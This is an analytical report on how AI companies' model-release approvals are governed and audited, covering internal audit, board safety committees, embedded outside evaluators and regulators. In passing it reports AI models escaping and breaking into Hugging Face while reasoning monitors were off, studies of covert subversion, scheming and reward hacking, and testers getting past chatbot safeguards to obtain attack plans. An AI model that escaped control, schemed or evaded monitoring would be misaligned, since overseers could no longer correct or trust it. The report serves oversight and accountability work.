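1. Did the evidence meet the thresholds in the framework on the day of the vote?
2. Did the model go ahead while an approver's safety objection was still open?
3. Does the digital fingerprint of the tested version match that of the version put into use?
4. Did the gate stop the model, or change the terms of its release?

All twelve files pass the threshold test. In two, the chair closed an objection that no one had answered. In one, the fingerprints differ because engineers kept training the model for two days after the safety tests. The gate didn't stop or change any of the twelve. That may be because all twelve were safe, but it gives the auditors reason to ask each approver privately what would have led them to refuse.

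They write up the most serious result in the usual form for an audit finding:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Rating | High |
| Finding | Two of 42 versions went into use without approval. In one of 12 sampled approvals, staff deployed a version that nobody had tested |
| Cause | Engineering teams classify their own updates, and the deployment system doesn't check for an approval |
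| Impact | A dangerous model could reach staff or customers without a decision |
| Recommendation | Block any version whose fingerprint has no matching approval; have someone outside engineering classify updates |
| Management's response | Agrees to the block; will consider the change in classification after the next release |
| Owner and deadline | Head of infrastructure, 31 March |

Management has accepted the technical fix but postponed the one that would take a decision away from engineers. The directors should see this before the next release, so the chief audit executive sends them the finding and management's response. In April, the auditors test the block by trying to deploy a harmless, unapproved model version.

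An audit like this is good at finding bypasses and broken rules, but it could still miss an empty approval.

### How little companies have promised

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On internal audit, seven companies scored 0%. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, while Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each received 25% for committing to some form of independent review.

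The twelve companies' overall scores for risk governance ranged from 7% at Cohere to 49% at Anthropic, with a median of 20%. A company that matched its best peer on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most of the missing commitments were ones a competitor had already made. The companies described their gates much better than any check on those gates, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for stating how they decide whether to go ahead with a model.

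Stelling and colleagues scored written promises, so a company with good auditors and a vague framework would score badly, and a company with poor auditors could score well if its framework was precise. Anthropic was the only company with a clearly defined executive risk officer, whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and overseeing how the company carried out its framework. This executive couldn't monitor the gate, because they would be checking their own approvals.

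Outside pressure has grown since that scoring. Many of the companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about how they manage the most serious risks, but lets them choose who. The in-house safety teams promised under the White House Accord will count as internal audit only if they report to directors and examine approvals as well as models.

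### Pressure to change a finding

Auditors who report to the board still depend on executives, who control their budgets, careers and daily working lives. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). Of these, 55% said they had been directed at least once to leave out or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told not to audit a high-risk area.

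In a much larger worldwide survey, which Rittenberg analysed in *Ethics and Pressure* (2016), about a quarter of respondents said they had been told to suppress or substantially change a valid finding. The survey included junior auditors, who are less likely to receive such an instruction themselves. Both surveys show that this pressure is an ordinary part of the job, but they asked about whole careers, so they don't measure how likely it is to affect any particular audit. They also can't show how often the auditors gave in.

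Internal auditors could face more pressure to soften their findings at an AI company, because a "high" rating on the release gate a week before a launch might cost the company more than most audit findings cost in other industries. Schuett notes that few people know both AI and internal auditing, and an auditor who doesn't fully understand a capability test is easier to talk out of a finding about it.

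Some safeguards are easy to adopt. The chief audit executive can send the draft finding to the directors and management at the same time, so that the directors can see any later softening, and can meet the directors regularly without executives present. Both safeguards depend on directors who want to know about problems.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can do

Unlike an auditor, a board committee has legal authority over the people who run the gate. Directors can demand any document, order a delay and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most explicit powers over model releases that any AI company has made public.

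When OpenAI set up a safety committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, helped lead it, so he was overseeing decisions for which he was responsible. He left the committee that September. Fortune (2024) reported that the new chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

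The committee's powers became harder to withdraw in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by the original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, set conditions for not opposing the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, has an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security, and may halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

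A committee's power to halt a model that is within the thresholds is especially valuable, because thresholds cover only dangers that someone foresaw. If the committee could act only when a model breached a threshold, it would have to approve a model with an alarming ability that nobody had thought to list.

The agreements are also meant to separate the committee from the business. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, though he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The committee's other three members also sit on the company's board, Fortune (2025) reported. The nonprofit must have a second director who serves only the nonprofit within a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

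Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026. Its review, together with the agreements, suggests how far each power goes in practice.

| Power or protection | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Approval right over safety and security decisions | OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which decisions count |
| Power to require safeguards or halt a release | The committee has to learn of the danger in time |
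| Chair receives what the company's board regularly receives, and anything more that it is given on AI safety | Management decides most of what the board is given |
| Directors may consider only the mission in safety matters, not shareholders' profits | Nobody can easily prove what a director had in mind |
| Second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026 | None named by early September; two new directors had joined both boards |

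The committee has formally requested a delay twice, and Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had also held up models many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a board committee can affect a release, but the public learned of it only because of a lawsuit. Six months earlier, Kolter had declined to tell Fortune whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Nobody outside knows which models it delayed, for how long or why.

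The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 shows why staff would matter. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and later acknowledged that it had not been running its monitors of the models' reasoning on the tests involved. An internal auditor could have found that gap beforehand by comparing the list of tests with the list of monitored ones. OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation, but hasn't disclosed whether anyone had told the members about the earlier escapes.

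If the safety committee has to agree before a model goes ahead, it is an approver, and the gate has two stages. That may well make the gate safer, but the committee can't then be the only monitor, since it would be judging its own decisions. The agreements require OpenAI to set up a separate Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors. That would be the natural body for internal auditors to report to on the whole gate, including the safety committee's part in it. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the Audit and Risk Committee exists.

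### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic chose a different way to protect its board from commercial pressure. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove some of its directors. Under the original design, the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the board.

The Trust influences approvals only indirectly, because trustees choose directors, directors oversee executives, and executives approve models. Choosing directors could shape the company over several years, but a disputed release may be settled within days. In its framework, as Stelling and colleagues scored it, Anthropic promised to share summaries of test results with both the board and the Trust. Trustees can ask questions about these summaries, but they still depend on management's account, as a director may. The 2023 design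 also let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, which matters more when anyone can buy the shares.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 subjects it to rules that don't apply to private AI companies. US exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. The New York Stock Exchange, unlike Nasdaq, also requires an internal audit function, which a newly listed company must have within a year.

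These requirements grew out of accounting scandals, and the audit committee's compulsory duties mostly concern financial statements and the accountants who check them. A listed AI company could meet all the requirements without an auditor ever examining the records of a model release. But the committee and auditors will already be in place, and a board could extend their work to the gate by adding a sentence to the committee's charter and some days to the audit plan.

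### What OpenAI's earlier board was told

In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had an early approval gate, a joint committee called the deployment safety board that reviewed new models and features before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, that winter Altman told OpenAI's directors the committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

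A further problem was that GPT-4 went into use in India through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, before the committee had reviewed it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

Toner made her accusations public in May 2024, in an interview that Fortune (2024) covered. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could hardly tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to the matter. He said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for Altman's dismissal. His reply addressed the board's motives but not whether the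 committee had approved three features or one.

In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Her testimony doesn't confirm Toner's account of the three features, because it concerns a different conversation. But it describes the same weakness, in which someone hears about a gate's decisions or requirements from the chief executive instead of from the people responsible for the gate.

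Musk's lawyers also argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that the lawyers' expert on nonprofit governance, asked to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct. His opinion is therefore not evidence of what happened. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) describes how the lawyers used former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Musk also owned a competing AI company. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Altman misled Murati or the board.

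Schuett, writing before most of this came out, thought it hard to tell what internal audit would have changed at OpenAI. The later details make that easier to answer on the narrow point about GPT-4. An auditor with access to the safety board's decisions would have needed only an afternoon to compare them with what Altman told the directors. But auditors could not have repaired the wider loss of trust. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

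The dismissal also showed the limits of the board's legal authority. The directors had the right to remove Altman, but staff threatened to leave in large numbers and he was back within days. Of the directors who had voted him out, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Directors will find it hard to use a power that could destroy the company. Because the current committee's power to delay one model is much smaller, they may be more willing to use it.

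### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors failed in a more ordinary way. Shareholders sued them in Delaware after two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Delaware law makes it very hard for shareholders to win suits against directors for failing to oversee a company. Shareholders must show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on the company's central risks, or that they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings. In September 2021, in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claims against the directors to go ahead on both grounds.

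The court noted that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on financial risk. The board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it, so directors heard about it only when managers chose to raise it. Staff had seen warning signs that never reached the board. The board did not hold a call about the first crash until weeks later, and attendance was optional.

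At that stage the court had to assume that the shareholders' account was true. The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The ruling is still a strong warning to directors of AI companies, because model safety is as central to their business as aircraft safety is to Boeing's. A board that never asks how its company approves models would be taking a legal as well as a moral risk.

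The legal standard is low, however. Directors who set up a safety committee, meet every quarter and look at management's slides have probably made the good-faith effort that the law requires, even if the slides are wrong. Boeing's shareholders could show that its board had no safety committee. OpenAI's directors in 2022 had a safety committee below them and asked about its decisions, but by Toner's account they still received a wrong answer.

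## Independent auditors and embedded evaluators

An internal auditor could have corrected what OpenAI's directors heard about the deployment safety board, but the correction would have reached only the directors. An outside auditor can also tell the public, which is the main reason to want one.

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast the company's progress was accelerating. An employee who noticed the same problem could have raised it with managers or the board, but readers of the public report might never have heard about it.

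Outsiders can also compare companies, while an internal auditor sees only one. For its pilot in February and March 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Someone who had read the approval files at all four companies would know whether it is normal for a committee never to vote no.

Outsiders also don't depend on the company's executives for performance reviews or promotions, though they may have other reasons to please the company, which usually chooses them and sometimes pays them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect an audit and may tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers.

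Competitors benefit too. If credible outside evidence showed that one developer's safeguards were working, others, such as OpenAI, would have one less excuse to adjust their own safeguards in response to a rival.

### Testing, compliance review and decision audit

Companies use "independent assessment" for several different services, and most of them don't involve looking at approvals.

Outside evaluators most commonly test models. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered skills such as planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists similar work on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, when Apollo looked for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (pursuing hidden goals). Approvers need these results, but the testers don't need to know how approvers used them.

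In a compliance review, outsiders compare what a company did with what it committed to in its safety framework. This covers part of the approval process, because frameworks usually specify who decides and on what evidence. A reviewer can find that the company bypassed the process or gave an approval that broke a clear rule. But a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework itself is good enough.

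A decision audit examines whether the approvers could have recognised an unacceptable model and refused it. The auditor needs the deliberation record, private interviews and, ideally, planted test cases.

The hypothetical committee's five members, who had no background in cybersecurity, received a 300-page safety case at noon and voted at 5 p.m. A tester might find that the model is dangerously good at hacking. A compliance reviewer would confirm that the committee had received the safety case, voted and recorded its reasons. The auditor of the decision would ask how much the members could have learned in those five hours.

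### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues examine six choices about reviews and combine the options into three packages. The choices are who reviews, what reviewers may see, how they score compliance, what they publish, whether a bad result delays anything, and when reviews happen.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm with specialists in the relevant fields |
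| Evidence | High-level documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical material |
| Scoring | Framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
| Publication | Only that a review took place | Overall result, with a private summary for key parties | Summary, with private details for key parties |
| Effect on the company's plans | None | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |
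| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

No type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. The paper rates the Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) high on risk management, compliance work, reputation and handling secrets, but low on knowledge of advanced AI. It rates evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo high on AI but low on compliance reviews, which they had never done when the paper appeared in May 2025. Hiring both types would combine their skills, although each firm may then assume that the other has checked something that neither has.

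The scoring method matters because a vague promise is easy to keep. For example, a reviewer checking OpenAI's 2025 rule that its advisory group reviews every deployment in scope could grade the rule as written. This takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation.

Alternatively, the company could turn the rule into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For this rule, they might be:

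- The deployment system blocks any model without a recorded review.
- Someone outside the model's team decides whether it is in scope.
- The group receives the reports at least three days before it makes its recommendation.

The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls. The paper's other option is a maturity scale, which grades each process from improvised to optimised, often with the third of five levels as the target. The scale suits processes that improve gradually, such as forecasting a model's abilities, but not an approval gate, because a committee could follow a mature, well-documented procedure and still approve everything.

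The minimalist package is too weak for a gate. The reviewer would read organisation charts and board minutes, the company would announce that a review had taken place, and no release would wait for the result. The White House Accord does not clearly rule out such a review.

Even the comprehensive package has the same timing problem as a yearly internal audit. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by events, and these make more sense here. A company could commission one after each major release and whenever it changes who may approve a model.

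Outside reviewers bring security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers and recording which files they open.

A more basic objection is that there is not yet enough to audit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She is right about such claims, and an auditor who certified a model as "low risk" would be promising more than the science supports. Approvals are easier to check, because an auditor can use existing methods to find out whether a test report arrived before the vote, or whether anyone answered Member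 C's objection.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. The level is higher when the auditor has more access and time, and when the conclusion depends less on trusting the company.

At level 1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited period and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they see more nonpublic information and look more closely at how the organisation works. Level 3 requires deeper access over a longer period, so auditors can check more of the company's account. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for advanced AI in general and level 2 as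 a near-term goal for the leading companies.

A level 1 auditor reviewing the release of model M might find the deliberation record supplied by the company convincing, but couldn't rule out a second, franker discussion in a private chat. Near level 4, the auditor would receive the record's digital fingerprint at each vote, take lists of running models directly from the deployment system, and choose whom to interview without asking permission.

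A high level doesn't show what the auditor examined. A company could give outsiders deep, continuous access to its models and training runs but close every approval meeting to them. Any published level should therefore come with a statement of whether it covers release decisions.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company wants outsiders to see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

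Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is also encouraging employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This could matter more than the hardware, because an auditor may learn from a casual conversation that a committee had stopped arguing.

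Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute these redactions publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Narrow categories can still cover important facts, as the redactions to METR's November assessment showed. However, METR began that assessment before Anthropic announced the new access, so it is imperfect evidence of how the new terms work.

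METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier see less, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and their behaviour.

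The lowest tier gives the public little assurance, because if no report appears, readers can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing or Anthropic refused permission. It may still be a sensible way for a company to try out an evaluator. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

METR could probably examine release decisions under these terms, since how a company approves models is one of its practices. But the terms don't require it to, and six people with access to almost everything may spend their time on the models instead.

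### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI calls all four "embedded", but readers can infer little from that term about what the evaluators may see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

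Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers. They will assess four claims, quoted by thezvi: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

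METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this work is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on another assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but have not settled its scope.

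Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and the results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the work is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

Transluce has the task closest to an approval gate. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted). They will see safety case documents, records of past tests and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

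Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public is left uninformed about the gate between research and internal use, where OpenAI's models caused the incidents of July 2026. The full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them. But that committee also takes part in approvals, so nobody outside the approval chain is certain to see the full findings.

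The two companies also intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. This is the only part of OpenAI's plans that clearly covers the approvers' work, and Transluce says the details are not final.

| Auditor and company | Task | Publication | May the auditor examine release decisions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
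| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices, with six staff | No veto; narrow redactions | Probably, as one of the company's practices |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Covert subversion by models; six staff, four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence | No |
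| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Publishes independently; OpenAI may request redactions | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability during training | Shares findings as work progresses | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests; six weeks | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models | Not in the pilot; in part, if the 2027 follow-up goes ahead |

### The attestation rule

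OpenAI controls what its assessors can do with what employees tell them. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest others. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

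Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because employees can be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour in a published report. When Apollo studies a model's behaviour, it can often check what it hears against logs.

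The rule would work badly in an audit of approvals. Suppose an approver tells the auditor, "We all knew we couldn't say no." No log would confirm it, so the auditor could publish the remark only if the company attested to its own gate failure. A better rule would let the auditor report such statements without names, label them as uncorroborated and print the company's reply beside them.

### Whether OpenAI follows its own rules

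Thezvi's main criticism of the first phase is that it falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. One gap thezvi lists is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected, arguing that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages. Lacking those messages might do little harm to a study of one training run, but it would be a serious problem for an audit of approvals, because staff are likely to raise their first doubts about a launch in a message to a colleague, well before the formal meeting. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"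 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Each engagement starts with an agreed scope, and assessors get access that fits it. The company says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. ITPro reports that OpenAI plans more embedded engagements after this first phase.

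A short, well-defined pilot is a sensible start, and the questions given to Apollo and METR are important. But the lack of standards for embedded assessments doesn't explain why nobody is checking compliance. Homewood and colleagues had described how to check it 18 months earlier, borrowing methods that banks and technology companies already use. OpenAI could ask an accounting firm to compare its list of running models with its list of safety reviews without first settling how an embedded evaluator should work.

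Unless someone makes that comparison, OpenAI could receive four favourable reports while a team was quietly moving models past the gate.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Six people is a very small team for a company the size of Anthropic. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that banks get whole teams of examiners. He also says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access means having as many documents to read as an employee does, and that a small team could spend most of its time just keeping up.

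Three outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Approvals produce far less material. A deliberation record might run to several hundred pages, which people can read themselves. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, allows a rough estimate of what regular audits would require. At one major release every 110 days, each company has about 3.3 releases a year. If auditing the decision behind each one took as much work as that assessment, the six signatories of the White House Accord would need:

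2.5 people × 11 weeks × 3.3 releases × 6 companies ≈ 545 person-weeks a year

That is about twelve full-time auditors, each working 46 weeks a year. The estimate is crude, but the number needed is closer to a dozen than to a thousand. METR was studying the speed of research, not approvals, and the estimate leaves out the many small updates that also pass through a gate.

Even a dozen may be hard to find, because few people understand both advanced AI and auditing, and those who do are in demand for other work. METR, for example, is already assessing models and monitoring systems at more than one company. It also describes an earlier exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. That work was useful, but the same person couldn't spend those weeks on approvals.

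An eleven-week audit that starts on release day also ends only about five weeks before the next major model is due, which leaves little time to fix a faulty gate. Auditors could work faster if they followed each approval as it happened instead of reconstructing it afterwards. By the same rough estimate, auditing Anthropic's major releases would occupy two of METR's six staff full-time, leaving four to study the models.

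## Government safety institutes and regulators

METR can work inside Anthropic, and Apollo inside OpenAI, because the companies agreed to it. A government can instead pass a law that requires a company to hand over its deliberation records and penalises it for refusing. Government inspectors don't rely on the company for fees or repeat invitations, and they answer to the public through legislatures and courts. If an approver told a government inspector that nobody had felt able to vote no, the company couldn't keep the remark out of the findings by declining to confirm it.

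The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, has shown how useful this independence can be. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the office's staff tested four AI products in the spring without telling the developers. All four resisted at some point, but the testers got around the safeguards and obtained each attack plan in under 12 hours. Outside experts confirmed that the plans could have worked. Approvers had let all four products through, but the test can't show whether they were careless, because the investigators didn't look at what the approvers knew at the time.

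The argument for government monitoring is strongest when the monitor can both understand a safety case and demand to see it. Safety institutes now have most of the expertise, while regulators have the legal powers but have only begun to use them on advanced AI.

### The British and American testing institutes

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 without statutory powers. Developers give the institute access to models by agreement, often before release, and its staff test what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Approvers can use the results, but the institute has no right to see how they do so, and it can't delay a launch.

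The institute knows what it told the company, when it did so, and what the company released afterwards. It could therefore notice if the company launched a model before the test report arrived, or with a weakness the report had described. An institute that kept and published a record comparing its reports with the company's releases would be doing a small part of a watcher's job.

Its American counterpart is a division of the Commerce Department, known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so all five leading American developers were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often supply models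 with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model itself can do. The center has no permanent legal standing and no authority to restrict a model.

The US center has since become weaker. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center, renamed CAISSI to include the words "super intelligence", had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

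A testing body can be independent of companies and still be subject to political pressure. In April, officials removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, but White House officials were worried about his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. A testing body in this position can still warn approvers privately, but if they ignore the warning, the public may never find out.

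### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also order a company to take a model off the European market.

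Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to send the EU AI Office, without being asked, a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they put the model on the European market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders contributed to the decision. No other government body receives such a direct account of an approval.

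But the company writes that account itself and needn't attach the votes or objections. To check it, the AI Office would have to ask for the underlying record. The office can demand any additional information needed to show that a company is complying with its duties, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.

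The code requires someone to give the board assurance about severe risks, so the office could also ask what this person told the board about the latest release and what evidence supported it. If the only evidence was a few slides from the team that built the model, the office would learn that nobody had independently checked the gate.

The office sent its first formal requests in late August. One set covered safety and security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The office hasn't named the recipients. These topics are closely related to the approval decision, but Mondaq's summary doesn't mention any questions about who approved a model or why. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the letters were titled "Simple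 request for information", a milder form than a request by formal decision.

The code's coverage is also uneven. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed none of it, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but the office may have to request information from Meta that other companies have promised to send.

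There is a larger gap for models that a company uses only internally, because the code's reports are due when a model goes on the market. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were not yet public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

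### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, goes further in covering internal use. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. A large developer that skips a review promised in its framework therefore breaks the law as well as its own policy.

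Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can sue a company for violations, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers.

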